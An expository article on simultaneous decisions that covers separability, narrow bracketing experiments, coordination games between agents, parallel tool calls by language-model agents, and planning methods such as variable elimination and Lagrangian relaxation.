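# Simultaneous decisions by AI agents: coordination and conflict

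## What simultaneous decisions are and when they depend on each other

Decisions are simultaneous when one or more agents must make all of them before anyone can observe the outcome of any of them. Each decision means picking one option from a set, and the combination of options picked is the joint choice. A traveller who books a flight and a hotel in one transaction makes two simultaneous decisions, and so do two drivers who approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends in fog. Economists, game theorists, planning researchers and database designers have each studied parts of the subject, mostly using different terms. It has recently become a practical concern for software agents that run on language models, because they often issue several instructions at once.

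Whether decisions are simultaneous depends more on information than on timing. Two orders that a buyer posts a week apart are still simultaneous if no news of the first arrives before the second goes out. Concurrent actions, by contrast, are actions whose execution, or the deliberation behind them, overlaps in time. Mausam and Weld, two computer scientists who work on automated planning, use "concurrent" for non-conflicting actions that an agent executes at once, whereas the standard models allow one action per step.

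Language-model agents can make simultaneous decisions without acting concurrently. A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop: it reads the situation, reasons, acts, and reads the result. The action is usually a tool call, which OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* defines as a response that specifies one of the available tools to run, such as a weather lookup with "Paris" as its argument. The developer's program runs the tool and returns the output to the model, which then answers or makes further calls. When one response contains several calls, the developer may run them all at once or one after another, according to *Parallel tool use*, Anthropic's equivalent page for the Claude models. The decisions are simultaneous either way, because the model wrote every call before it saw any result, but the actions are concurrent only if the developer runs the calls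 at the same time.

### Who decides, and for what

The same problem arises in three settings. In the simplest, one agent has several decisions to make and controls all of them. The future is the only thing it doesn't know, and its main difficulty is the number of possible joint choices. Ten decisions with four options each give 4¹⁰ joint choices, a little over a million.

Sometimes a single decision serves several objectives. A doctor who sets the dose of a painkiller affects both the patient's pain and alertness, and the best dose for one may be bad for the other.

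In a simultaneous decision, several agents each control one part of the joint choice, and none can see what the others are picking. Even if they all want the same result, they may not get it, as the tables below show.

### When decisions can be taken apart

Suppose an agent picks a from one set of options and b from another, and U(a,b) is the value of the pair. The agent can safely treat the decisions one at a time if the value is a sum, U(a,b) = f(a) + g(b), and every combination of an a with a b is feasible. When the agent compares two candidates a and a′ with b fixed, g(b) cancels, so the comparison depends only on f and comes out the same for every b. The best a is therefore whatever maximises f, and likewise the best b is whatever maximises g. The agent can have both because every combination is feasible. Such decisions are separable, meaning that the best option in each is the same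 whatever the agent picks in the others.

The same condition applies to agents that act repeatedly. The usual model for these is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, and a payoff for each move. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies an action for every input the agent may receive, which in a Markov decision process is the current state. In *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes*, Singh and Cohn consider an agent that runs several such processes side by side and whose payoffs add up. They note that if the agent can choose its action in each process freely, the obvious solution is to act optimally in each. More typically, they add, an action in one process restricts the actions available in the others.

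The doctor's dose shows why both halves of the condition matter. The doctor may value pain relief and alertness as a simple sum, but one dose determines both, so the doctor can't choose the best dose for pain and the best dose for alertness separately. When one decision serves several objectives, the feasibility half fails even if the values add.

Economists also use a weaker, ordinal notion of separability that does not require a sum. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) defines preferences as separable if, for any group of components, the ranking of two ways of filling in that group does not change with the remaining components. A product of two positive functions, f(a) × g(b), meets this definition, as does a sum. The stronger requirement of a sum matters when options have costs or outcomes are uncertain.

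A quick check shows whether two decisions with two options each interact. If the value U is the sum of one part for each decision, then U(a,b) + U(a′,b′) must equal U(a,b′) + U(a′,b). The difference between the two sides measures how far the decisions interact. It is large, for example, when an agent books a flight and a hotel for a traveller to whom Paris is worth 10, Rome is worth 8, and a flight to one city with a hotel in the other is worth nothing.

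| | Hotel in Paris | Hotel in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| **Flight to Paris** | 10 | 0 |
| **Flight to Rome** | 0 | 8 |

The matching pairs sum to 18 and the mismatched pairs to 0. The Paris flight's value depends on the hotel. It is worth 10 more than the Rome flight if the hotel is in Paris and 8 less if the hotel is in Rome. An agent that controls both bookings picks the pair with the highest value in the table. It goes wrong only if it judges each booking without considering the other, which economists call narrow bracketing.

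An agent can discard some options without knowing the other decision. For example, a flight to Oslo, where no hotel is on offer, would yield 0 in both columns. It would be a dominated choice, meaning that another available option does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Neither the Paris flight nor the Rome flight dominates the other.

The table can also be used to measure how much an agent loses by deciding simultaneously. Suppose the Paris flight has a 50% chance of being sold out, the Rome flight is certain, and a failed booking carries no penalty. An agent that must send both bookings together gets 5 on average from Paris and 8 from Rome, so it books Rome. An agent that can wait for the airline's reply tries Paris first and falls back on Rome, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9 on average. Having to commit before the airline replies therefore lowers the expected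 payoff by 1, even though the agent reasons perfectly.

### How the condition fails

The feasibility half fails when decisions share a resource or budget. Singh and Cohn's example of a shared resource is a job shop, where one machine cannot serve two jobs at once. For a shared budget, suppose an agent has ten minutes of computing time to check two reports. A thorough check takes eight minutes and is worth 12, a quick one takes four and is worth 9, and skipping is worth 0. A thorough check is the best choice for each report considered alone, but two thorough checks need sixteen minutes. If the agent checks the first report thoroughly, it has too little time left to check the second, and the total is 12. Two quick checks take eight minutes and are worth 18.

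Operations researchers have a standard model for this situation, the weakly coupled Markov decision process. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs*, describe it as N smaller processes that evolve independently, given their states and the actions taken in them. Each action has a cost of one or more types, and at every step the total cost of each type must stay within its budget. In machine maintenance, for example, each machine wears out independently of the others, but they all share a limited number of mechanics. *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (2026) calls the budgets the "only obstacle" to solving each process separately. This is the mildest of the failures, because the total value is still the sum of the separate values and only the available combinations of actions are restricted.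 With one budget and costs that do not vary with the state, a natural approach is to rank the states by urgency and act on the most urgent first until the budget runs out. Hong and colleagues point out that this is no longer as simple when there are several budgets and the costs depend on the state, because a single ranking does not determine how to balance one budget against another.

Effects can also interact when every combination is feasible. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, give an example with two attributes, health and wealth. Being healthy and wealthy is worth 5, healthy but not wealthy 2, wealthy but not healthy 1, and neither 0. Health is better than illness at either level of wealth, and wealth is better than poverty in either state of health, so an agent that could freely choose both would do so without needing to consider them together.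 But the values are not additive, because having both is worth 5, while the values of having each alone add up to only 3.

The gap of 2 affects the expected value when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose health and wealth each have a probability of one half. If they are independent, the four outcomes are equally likely and the expected value is 2. If they always occur together or not at all, the expected value is 2.5, although each still has a probability of one half. Bacchus and Grove show that utility is a sum exactly when the agent cares only about each attribute's probability, and not about any correlation between the attributes.

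It also shows up when the projects take effort. Suppose health and wealth each take effort that lowers the agent's payoff by 2.2. Health alone then yields 2 − 2.2 = −0.2, wealth alone yields 1 − 2.2 = −1.2, and both together yield 5 − 4.4 = 0.6. An agent that evaluates each project without considering the other rejects both and misses the best joint choice. Economists call options that raise each other's value complements, and options that lower each other's value substitutes. According to *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020), an economic model can safely treat decisions one by one when there are no complements or substitutes across them.

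The last failure is easy to overlook because the outcomes add up, but the value of the total is not the sum of their separate values. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, study two choices X and Y where only the sum matters, such as total hours and total pay. They prove that separate and joint judgement agree on every possible menu only if value is additive, U(X+Y) = U(X) + U(Y). If U is a continuous function of real numbers, it must then be linear, but hardly anyone's dislike of work is linear, since the thirtieth task is more tiring than the first. Suppose the tedium of n tasks is equivalent to losing n²/100 dollars, and two clients each offer a worker $4 for 15 tasks. One job pays $4 and brings $2.25 of tedium, for a gain of $1.75. Both jobs together pay $8 and bring $9 of tedium, for a loss of $1. The two decisions conflict because each is acceptable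 alone, but together they are worse than the available alternative of taking one job.

Risk causes the same problem, and deciding separately is safe only in a narrow range of cases. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker consider a person who faces several independent gambles at once and receives the sum of the winnings. Suppose she would pay up to £2 to avoid one gamble, but only £1 to avoid the same gamble when all its prizes are higher by a fixed amount. She is offered the chance to avoid the first for £1.80 and the second for £1.20. If she judges each offer alone, she accepts the first and declines the second, so she spends £1.80 and keeps one gamble. Declining the first and accepting the second would have left her with the same risk and 60p more. Her combination is dominated, and no one who prefers more money to less would pick it from a list of the four combinations.

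Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that such a trap exists whenever the amount a person would give up to avoid a gamble changes as the prizes shift up or down. In standard expected-utility theory, only utility functions with constant absolute risk aversion avoid the trap. These functions are linear for a risk-neutral agent and exponential otherwise, with the form −e^(−rx) for an agent who dislikes risk. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, an agent with exponential utility facing independent gambles can optimize each factor separately.

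### Two agents, two tables

Now suppose the bookings are split between two agents. One chooses the flight and the other the hotel, neither sees the other's choice, and both receive the payoff in the table. The payoffs are the same as before, but neither agent can choose the best combination alone. This is a coordination problem because each agent does best by matching the other. A Nash equilibrium is a joint choice from which no agent can gain by changing only its own option. The travel table has two equilibria in which neither agent randomises, Paris with Paris and Rome with Rome. Rome with Rome is an equilibrium because an agent that switches to Paris by itself reduces the payoff from 8 to 0. Two agents with identical aims can therefore settle on the worse trip, with neither having a reason to switch on its own.

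An agent's best choice depends on what it expects the other agent to choose. If the flight agent assigns probability p to a Paris hotel, the expected payoff is 10p for the Paris flight and 8(1 − p) for the Rome flight. Paris is better when p exceeds 8/18, or about 44%. The hotel agent has to make the same calculation and knows that the flight agent does too, and the payoffs do not determine what either should expect.

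In the second table, two coding agents each receive 5 if they take different jobs and 0 if they take the same job.

| | Agent 2 fixes the bug | Agent 2 writes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 fixes the bug** | 0 | 5 |
| **Agent 1 writes the tests** | 5 | 0 |

This is an anti-coordination game, in which each agent does best by choosing differently from the other. It again has two equilibria without randomising, but this time they are equally good. On paper it is the same problem as before, since swapping the two columns produces a coordination table with equal prizes, but the two games differ in practice when the agents are alike. Two copies of one program that follow the same fixed policy on the same input will make the same choice. This helps in the travel table, where only matching choices have value, but guarantees a payoff of zero here. To choose differently, such agents need some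 asymmetry from outside the payoffs, such as a number assigned to each agent, a random draw or a message.

Real agents rarely see such a table, and their decisions may interact through data they both use. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe one coding agent that reads a file of helper functions and starts to write a feature that uses one of them. Meanwhile, a second agent tidies the helper file and renames that function. Each agent has done its own job correctly, but the program no longer runs. Database theorists would say that the execution was not serializable, meaning that the agents could not have produced this result by working one after the other, in either order.

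Anthropic's guidance on batches of tool calls is roughly the separability condition. Independent calls that only read information are usually safe to run in parallel, while Anthropic suggests that tools with side effects, shared state or a required order might be better run in sequence. If the model keeps batching calls that depend on each other, the developer can instruct it to batch only independent ones. OpenAI's guide describes a stricter remedy, a setting that allows the model at most one call per turn. Both remedies sacrifice some speed to let the agent see one result before it commits to the next step.

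Making agents take turns can cause deadlock, a state in which each agent waits for something another holds, so none proceeds. Suppose each agent locks a file before editing it so that nobody else can change it in the meantime. Agent 1 locks the main program and waits for the helper file, while agent 2 locks the helper file and waits for the main program. Each lock was a sensible precaution, but the agents will wait indefinitely unless one releases its lock or something outside intervenes.

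## Judging each decision on its own

Narrow bracketing does no harm when the decisions are separable. When they are not, it can lead an agent to a combination of choices that it would reject if it bracketed broadly, that is, if it judged the choices together. The best-known example involves only two decisions with two options each.

### The pair of gambles

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 150 university students to imagine facing two decisions at once and to examine both before choosing.

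| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | A: a sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| | B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| **Two** | C: a sure loss of $750 | 13% |
| | D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

Most of the students (73%) chose A with D, and only 3% chose B with C. To compare the pairs, we can add $240 to each outcome of D for the sure gain in A, and subtract $750 from each outcome of B for the sure loss in C.

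| Pair | With 25% probability | With 75% probability |
|---|---|---|
| **A with D** | gain $240 | lose $760 |
| **B with C** | gain $250 | lose $750 |

B with C is better by $10 whether the gamble goes well or badly. When Tversky and Kahneman showed these two combinations to another 86 people, all of them chose B with C.

Each of the popular choices makes sense by itself. A is worth $10 less than B on average, a small amount to give up for certainty. C and D both lose $750 on average, but D leaves some chance of losing nothing. Tversky and Kahneman explain the pattern by how people value gains and losses. An extra $10 matters less on top of $110 than on top of $10, and the same goes for losses, so people tend to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. People also give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which makes a sure gain look better and a sure loss look worse.

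The size of the effect varies a lot between experiments. Rabin and Weizsäcker report that 60% of Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose A with D in a version with small real payments. In their own laboratory, with pounds instead of dollars and every amount divided by 100, only 28% did. The share was 34% with small hypothetical payments and about 60% with large ones. They also wrote three new problems in which the mistake costs $50 or $75, and 40% to 50% of participants still made it.

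Listing the four combinations cut the share choosing A with D to zero in the laboratory and to 6% in a survey of the US public. This is good evidence that presenting the decisions separately causes the mistake. The one exception was a new problem in which 29% of people chose a dominated combination even from the full list, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they do not understand why.

### Which preferences are safe

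Option D is option B with every prize $1,000 lower. Someone who picks A with D therefore pays $10 to avoid a gamble and then accepts the same gamble with lower prizes. Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem, which the £1.80 and £1.20 offers illustrated earlier, shows how general this mistake is.

They define a gamble's risk premium as its average payoff minus the sure amount that the person considers equally good. Suppose a person's premium for some gamble is π, and it falls to π′ when every prize is shifted by the same fixed amount. Then for any δ below π − π′, there is a pair of independent two-option decisions in which narrow bracketing costs her at least δ for certain.

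The proof constructs the pair in the same way as the £1.80 and £1.20 offers. One sure payment is slightly less than π below the first gamble's average, so she takes it. The other is slightly more than π′ below the second gamble's average, so she declines it. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, anyone who prefers A to B has a premium above $10 for B, and anyone who prefers D to C has a negative premium for D. The two premiums therefore differ by more than $10, and choosing A and D leaves a person $10 worse off than choosing B and C.

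The argument assumes only that the person prefers more money to less, can rank any two gambles, and considers each gamble as good as some sure amount of money. She need not maximise expected utility, so the result also holds in theories where people distort probabilities.

A narrow bracketer with constant absolute risk aversion avoids dominated combinations of choices, because shifting all the prizes by the same amount leaves its risk premium unchanged, but only if the gambles are independent. Suppose an agent with the utility function −e^(−0.01x) can accept either or both of two bets on a single coin toss. One bet wins $100 on heads and loses $90 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each is worth $5 on average, but an agent judging each bet separately is risk-averse enough to decline both, even though accepting both would guarantee a $10 gain. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that for every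 narrow bracketer who is not risk neutral, some series of correlated gambles leads to a dominated combination of choices.

An agent can also go wrong when it considers these bets together. If it adds up the payoffs but treats the bets as if they depended on separate tosses, it sees a 25% chance of losing $180 and again declines. Zhang (2021), in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk*, calls this correlation neglect and separates it from narrow bracketing, in which an agent may understand how the risks are related and still decide on each bet in isolation. Showing the agent both bets at once would not correct correlation neglect.

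How much a narrow bracketer can lose depends on how far her preferences are from constant absolute risk aversion. Rabin and Weizsäcker measure this distance in money, as the smallest horizontal gap between her utility curve and any curve with constant absolute risk aversion over a given range of prizes. They prove that for some pair of decisions within that range, narrow bracketing costs her almost the whole gap. For most utility functions economists use, the gap grows without limit as the range widens, but Rabin and Weizsäcker doubt that people would keep bracketing narrowly when the stakes are very large.

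Paying partial attention to the other decisions doesn't remove the danger either. Suppose a person maximises a weighted average of her utility from the total and the sum of her utilities from each decision alone. Unless her utility function belongs to the safe family, any positive weight on the separate utilities will lead her to pick a dominated combination in some pair of decisions.

These proofs all show that bad pairs exist, but they don't establish how often anyone faces one. Still, when an agent makes many varied decisions, a single bad pair among them is enough to make its overall choice dominated, no matter how well it handles the rest.

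### Testing for narrow bracketing

No broad bracketer who prefers more money to less would choose A with D, so a person who chooses that combination does not bracket broadly. That person may not bracket narrowly either, because a student who gave some weight to the other decision, or who answered carelessly, might also have chosen A with D. Ellis and Freeman point out that each of the four possible combinations is consistent with narrow bracketing under some preferences, so no combination the students chose could have ruled it out.

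The other combinations are even less informative. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiment with real payments, the 72% who didn't choose A with D could have been bracketing either way. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated from their survey that about 89% of people bracket narrowly, but their statistical model assumed that everyone has the same attitude to risk and that each person brackets either fully narrowly or fully broadly. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) points out that no experiment can distinguish the two kinds of bracketing if a person's preferences are additive.

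Ellis and Freeman designed their experiments so that subjects' choices could contradict either kind of bracketing. Each subject went through five rounds, each with one or two parts. In every part, the subject divided a budget between two goods. Payment depended only on the total across the parts of a round, and the experimenters paid for one randomly chosen round so that the rounds would not affect one another.

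The test for narrow bracketing repeats the same menu in several rounds, sometimes alone and sometimes next to another menu. A narrow bracketer must choose the same thing from it every time. The test for broad bracketing uses only the total from each round. If two rounds offer overlapping sets of totals, a broad bracketer's choices must be consistent between them. A broad bracketer must also never choose a total when another available total has more of one good and at least as much of the other.

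The experiments covered three kinds of choice:

- In the risk experiment, 99 subjects divided tokens between an asset that paid if a die showed 1 to 3 and one that paid if it showed 4 to 6.
- In the social experiment, 102 subjects divided money between two anonymous people.
- In the shopping experiment, 101 subjects bought imaginary apples and oranges, and a known formula turned the final basket into money.

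One round of the risk experiment shows how the predictions differ. In one part, each of 10 tokens buys either $1 on a low roll or $1.20 on a high roll. In the other part, each of 16 tokens buys $1 on whichever roll the subject picks. A broad bracketer who dislikes risk puts all 10 tokens on the high roll, where they earn more, then evens out the total payoff by putting 14 of the other tokens on the low roll and 2 on the high, which guarantees $14. The most common choice was to balance each part separately, with 4 tokens on the low roll and 6 on the high in the first part, and 8 on each in the second. This pays $12 on a low roll and $15.20 on a high one, which is riskier and averages 40 cents less. Only one subject came close to the guaranteed $14.

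Across the three experiments, Ellis and Freeman found that 40–43% of subjects were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing. Because many subjects failed both tests, Ellis and Freeman classified subjects by the model that came closest to their answers, penalizing models that allow almost anything. The penalty matters for partial bracketing because, of about 63 million possible sets of answers in the risk experiment, narrow bracketing allows 87 if the subject may make one small slip, while partial bracketing allows about 200,000. With the penalty, narrow bracketing best described 74% of subjects, broad bracketing 13% and intermediate models 6%. A 2023 draft gives the breakdown by experiment.

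| Experiment | Narrow | Broad | Intermediate | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | 78% | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| **Social** | 75% | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| **Shopping** | 67% | 27% | 5% | 1% |

The shopping results are the easiest to interpret because the formula determines the best basket. In the shopping rounds with two parts, narrow bracketers earned on average $1.34 less than broad bracketers. Broad bracketing was also most common in the shopping task, possibly because the task was more familiar or had a correct answer, but Ellis and Freeman could not tell which explanation was right.

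Bracketing also affects what an observer can learn from a single choice. In one part of the social experiment, the broad bracketers gave $14 to one person and $2 to the other, which looks like indifference to fairness. In the other part of the same round, they gave the first person nothing and the second $12, so each ended up with $14. Similarly, a narrow bracketer who turns down a small favourable gamble may be only slightly averse to risk, but a broad bracketer who does so must be extremely averse, because the gamble barely changes her overall wealth.

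### When narrow bracketing is worth it

Narrow bracketing saves effort. With the earlier ten decisions of four options each, an agent that takes them separately evaluates only 40 options instead of every combination. Zhang describes narrow bracketing as a simplifying heuristic, since a local optimum is easier to find than a global one. Tversky and Kahneman thought that practical problems such as choosing an investment portfolio were too complex for people to combine the options without computational aids, even if they wanted to.

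This defence has a mathematical version. Zhang summarises a 2021 result by Modibo Camara, who applied ideas from computational complexity to expected-utility theory. Camara shows that choosing over many decisions is computationally tractable only if the utility function is close to a sum of separate parts, and that the tractable method involves narrow bracketing. An agent whose decisions interact heavily may therefore have no quick way to find the best combination of choices.

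None of this excuses the mistake in small problems. Tversky and Kahneman's students had only four combinations to compare, and Ellis and Freeman's shoppers had a table listing the payoff of every possible basket. The effort of comparing combinations can't be the whole explanation if people still bracket narrowly after looking at both parts, and Ellis and Freeman have some evidence that they do. In an online version of the risk experiment, 102 subjects saw the two parts of a round on separate tabs. Of the 28 who opened both tabs before finalising their choices in both two-part rounds, 21 were narrow bracketers. In an online version of the shopping experiment, 16 subjects used a calculator to work out the payoff of a basket available only by combining both parts. Nine were narrow bracketers and three were broad.

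Telling people to look at both parts did not help much either. In the risk experiment, Ellis and Freeman gave this instruction to some of their 200 online subjects and showed some of them both parts side by side. Neither change had a detectable effect on how people bracketed, but only 2 of the 200 bracketed broadly, which left little to compare. Ellis and Freeman suspect that stronger prompts or decision aids might work better.

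Ellis and Freeman found few intermediate cases, which suggests to them that narrow bracketing is a rule of thumb rather than a bias built into people's preferences. People may not know how to combine the parts, may not realise how much they would gain by doing so, or may want an easier task. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies. Someone who lacks a method needs a tool, while someone who underestimates the gain needs to see how much is at stake.

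### Language models

A developer can make a language-model agent bracket narrowly without meaning to. If a program sends the model each decision in a separate prompt, and no prompt mentions the other decisions, the model can't take them into account, however capable it is. Putting all the decisions in one prompt makes broad bracketing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Tversky and Kahneman's students had both decisions in front of them, and many still bracketed narrowly.

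It is not yet known whether language models use that opportunity, and the available evidence is indirect. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, all written by psychologists to reveal human biases. The more advanced and larger models were more rational on beliefs but less rational on preferences. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer, which departs from expected utility, to four of the six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so on one.

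To illustrate the method, Bini and colleagues describe a problem from 1979 that is closely related to bracketing. People imagine that they have received $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. Most take the sure gain. The same people then imagine that they have received $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most take the gamble. Yet both problems offer the same final amounts, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. People evidently judge the choice without adding the money they already have. Ellis and Freeman treat this as a special case of bracketing in which one of the two parts has only one option.

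A count of human-like answers to six questions does not separate this fault from others, such as a dislike of risk. Bini and colleagues began the study in 2023, so the models are also several generations old. The results are still relevant to agents that receive their decisions in separate prompts. A model that avoids risk among gains and seeks it among losses, as people do, has the preferences that Tversky and Kahneman's problem exploits. Bini and colleagues found that telling a model to think as a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers only modestly more rational. Even a prompt that fully succeeded would not be enough, because an agent that brackets narrowly falls into Rabin and Weizsäcker's trap under most expected-utility preferences.

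A direct test would give a model the same two decisions, once in a single prompt and once in separate prompts, and compare the combinations it picks. The original amounts would be a poor choice because the famous problem and its answer may be in the model's training data. The test would also need Ellis and Freeman's repeated menus, because without them it could show that a model fails to bracket broadly but not that it brackets narrowly.

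Language models can also rank the same two options differently depending on the question, a fault that is easy to confuse with narrow bracketing. For example, a model may say it prefers an 80% chance of $100 to a riskier 20% chance of $400, then, in a separate session, put a higher selling price on the riskier gamble. Recent models often contradict themselves in this way, even at their highest reasoning settings. This differs from narrow bracketing because there is no second decision for the model to overlook. A model that brackets narrowly can rank every option consistently and still choose a dominated combination.

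Inconsistent answers can hide narrow bracketing in an experiment. A model whose answers vary between sessions may choose differently when a menu is repeated, and so appear not to bracket narrowly, even though it never considered the other decision. An experimenter would have to put each menu to the model many times, alone and in combination, to tell whether the other decision made any difference.

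## Planning several choices as one

An agent that brackets broadly, making its decisions together, still has to find the best combination of options. With n decisions of k options each, there are kⁿ combinations. Twenty yes-or-no decisions give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and each additional one doubles the number. A computer can check a million combinations, but 60 yes-or-no decisions give more than 10¹⁸, and an agent that acts repeatedly has to solve the problem again at every step.

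If any joint choice could be the best, and the values of the others reveal nothing about it, the agent has to try them all. Planning methods that avoid this rely on some regularity in how the decisions interact. For example, each decision may interact directly with only a few others, or the decisions may interact only through a shared budget. An agent that doesn't know the values in advance can try to learn a separate value for each decision, but this is reliable only under a stricter condition.

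### Eliminating one decision at a time

When the total value is a sum of terms that each depend on only a few decisions, the problem can be drawn as a coordination graph, as Guestrin, Koller and Parr do in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*. The graph has a node for each agent's decision and an edge between any two decisions that affect the same term and so must be coordinated. If each term depends on only one decision, the decisions are separable and the graph has no edges.

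In a chain, each decision interacts only with its neighbours. *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) gives the example of four agents whose total value is Q₁₂(a₁,a₂) + Q₂₃(a₂,a₃) + Q₃₄(a₃,a₄), where aᵢ is the action of agent i. The same structure could describe one traveller's choices over a day: an early or late flight, a hotel in the centre or at the airport, dinner out or in the hotel, and then the theatre or an early night.

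| Flight and hotel | Hotel and dinner | Dinner and evening |
|---|---|---|
| Early, centre: 6 | Centre, out: 4 | Out, theatre: 5 |
| Early, airport: 2 | Centre, in: 1 | Out, early night: 2 |
| Late, centre: 3 | Airport, out: 0 | In, theatre: 0 |
| Late, airport: 7 | Airport, in: 3 | In, early night: 4 |

Variable elimination finds the best day by removing one decision at a time, here starting from the end of the chain.

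1. **Evening.** After dinner out, the theatre is better (5 against 2). After dinner in, the early night is better (4 against 0). The agent records both answers and removes the evening from the problem.
2. **Dinner.** With a central hotel, dinner out leads to 4 + 5 = 9 and dinner in to 1 + 4 = 5. At the airport, dinner out leads to 0 + 5 = 5 and dinner in to 3 + 4 = 7. The agent records 9 for the centre and 7 for the airport.
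3. **Hotel.** With the early flight, the centre leads to 6 + 9 = 15 and the airport to 2 + 7 = 9. With the late flight, the centre leads to 3 + 9 = 12 and the airport to 7 + 7 = 14.
4. **Flight.** The early flight leads to 15 and the late flight to 14, so the agent takes the early one.

The agent then goes back through its records, which pair the early flight with the central hotel, the central hotel with dinner out, and dinner out with the theatre. An agent that picked the best flight and hotel before looking at the rest of the day would have chosen the late flight and the airport hotel, worth 7 together, and finished with a total of 14.

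The answer is exact because, once dinner is fixed, nothing else affects which evening is best. With four decisions, this saves little work, since the tables hold 12 numbers and there are only 16 joint choices. With 20 yes-or-no decisions in a chain, the agent makes 76 local evaluations (19 tables of four numbers) instead of comparing 1,048,576 joint choices, and each additional decision adds four evaluations.

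Loops increase the computation the method needs. Guestrin and colleagues give an example of four agents in a ring, where agent 4 interacts with agents 2 and 3. Agent 4's best action depends on what both of them do, so eliminating agent 4 produces a new table that links agents 2 and 3, which were not directly linked before. The induced width is the largest number of decisions in any table that elimination produces. It is 1 for a chain and 2 for a ring, and computation grows exponentially with this width rather than with the total number of decisions.

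The order of elimination also matters. Suppose one central decision interacts with 19 others, which don't interact among themselves. Eliminating the outer decisions first again takes 76 evaluations, but eliminating the central one first means examining every joint choice, because the agent has to find the best central option for each of the 2¹⁹ combinations of the others. Finding the best order is NP-complete, so no one knows a fast method that always succeeds, although *Exploiting Anonymity in Approximate Linear Programming* (2015) notes that good rules of thumb exist. When every decision interacts with every other, the agent has to examine every joint choice whatever order it uses.

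Separate agents can carry out the elimination themselves by sending messages, and each needs to communicate with only some of the others. They must do this before they act, so the method doesn't help agents that have to choose without communicating.

Guestrin and colleagues extended the method to agents that act repeatedly, where an action's value includes its later effects. They approximated the long-run value as a weighted sum of functions that each depend on a few parts of the system. They found the weights by linear programming, which optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. The agents then used elimination to choose a joint action at each step.

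They tested this on simulated computer networks in which each agent decides whether to reboot one machine. Rebooting repairs the machine but loses its current job, while a dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. A network of 30 machines has more than 10²⁸ states and about a billion joint actions. For most network types they tried, computing time grew only in proportion to the number of agents. The resulting policies also did better than two earlier methods in which agents share rewards or value estimates. In a network with a central server, the agents rebooted a faulty server even when it was busy, but let a faulty outer machine finish its job or die before rebooting it.

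One network, a ring of rings, could not be solved when the value function included terms for pairs of neighbouring machines, because the induced width was too large. The method can also fail less visibly when the true value isn't close to a sum of local terms. Elimination then finds the exact optimum of a function that approximates the true value poorly, and Guestrin and colleagues say there is in general no guarantee of how good their approximation is.

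*Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023) applies coordination graphs to agents that observe only part of their situation. For each pair of linked agents, the planner estimates the total value given those two agents' actions, then looks for the joint action with the highest sum of estimates. It can search by variable elimination or by max-plus, in which linked agents repeatedly exchange messages about how good their options are. Max-plus avoids building large tables, but it can miss the best joint action when the graph has loops.

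### Putting a price on a shared resource

A shared budget links every decision to every other, so elimination on the coordination graph saves no computation. But the decisions affect each other only through how much of the budget they use. The agent can therefore set a penalty λ for each unit of the resource and make each decision separately, maximising its value minus λ times the amount it uses. The agent raises λ if total use exceeds the budget and lowers it if some of the budget is left over.

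The method is called Lagrangian relaxation because it replaces a strict limit with a charge. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that the charge can be useful for any set of options, however irregular their values and resource use. Suppose that at some rate of charge the decisions produce a combination x. If another combination used no more of the resource but was worth more, its value minus its charge would also be higher, and it would have been selected instead. So x is the best use of the amount it uses, and if that amount is exactly the budget, x solves the original problem. Everett calls the method "fail-safe" because it may find no solution, but any solution it finds is correct.

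Charging a single price per unit of budget can fail to select the best combination of options. For example, an agent has a budget of 8 and can take or leave each of three options. Option A is worth 10 and costs 6, B is worth 7 and costs 4, and C is worth 6 and costs 4. The best affordable combination is B and C, which costs 8 and is worth 13. Each option is attractive only when the price is below its value per unit of cost, which is 1.67 for A, 1.75 for B and 1.50 for C. Any price low enough to make C attractive also makes A attractive, so no price selects only B and C.

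| Price per unit | Options selected | Total cost | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Above 1.75** | none | 0 | 0 |
| **1.67 to 1.75** | B | 4 | 7 |
| **1.50 to 1.67** | A and B | 10 | 17 |
| **Below 1.50** | A, B and C | 14 | 23 |

No price leads to buying only B and C, because any price low enough to make C attractive also makes A attractive. The only affordable purchase that a price can produce is B alone, which is worth little more than half the best total.

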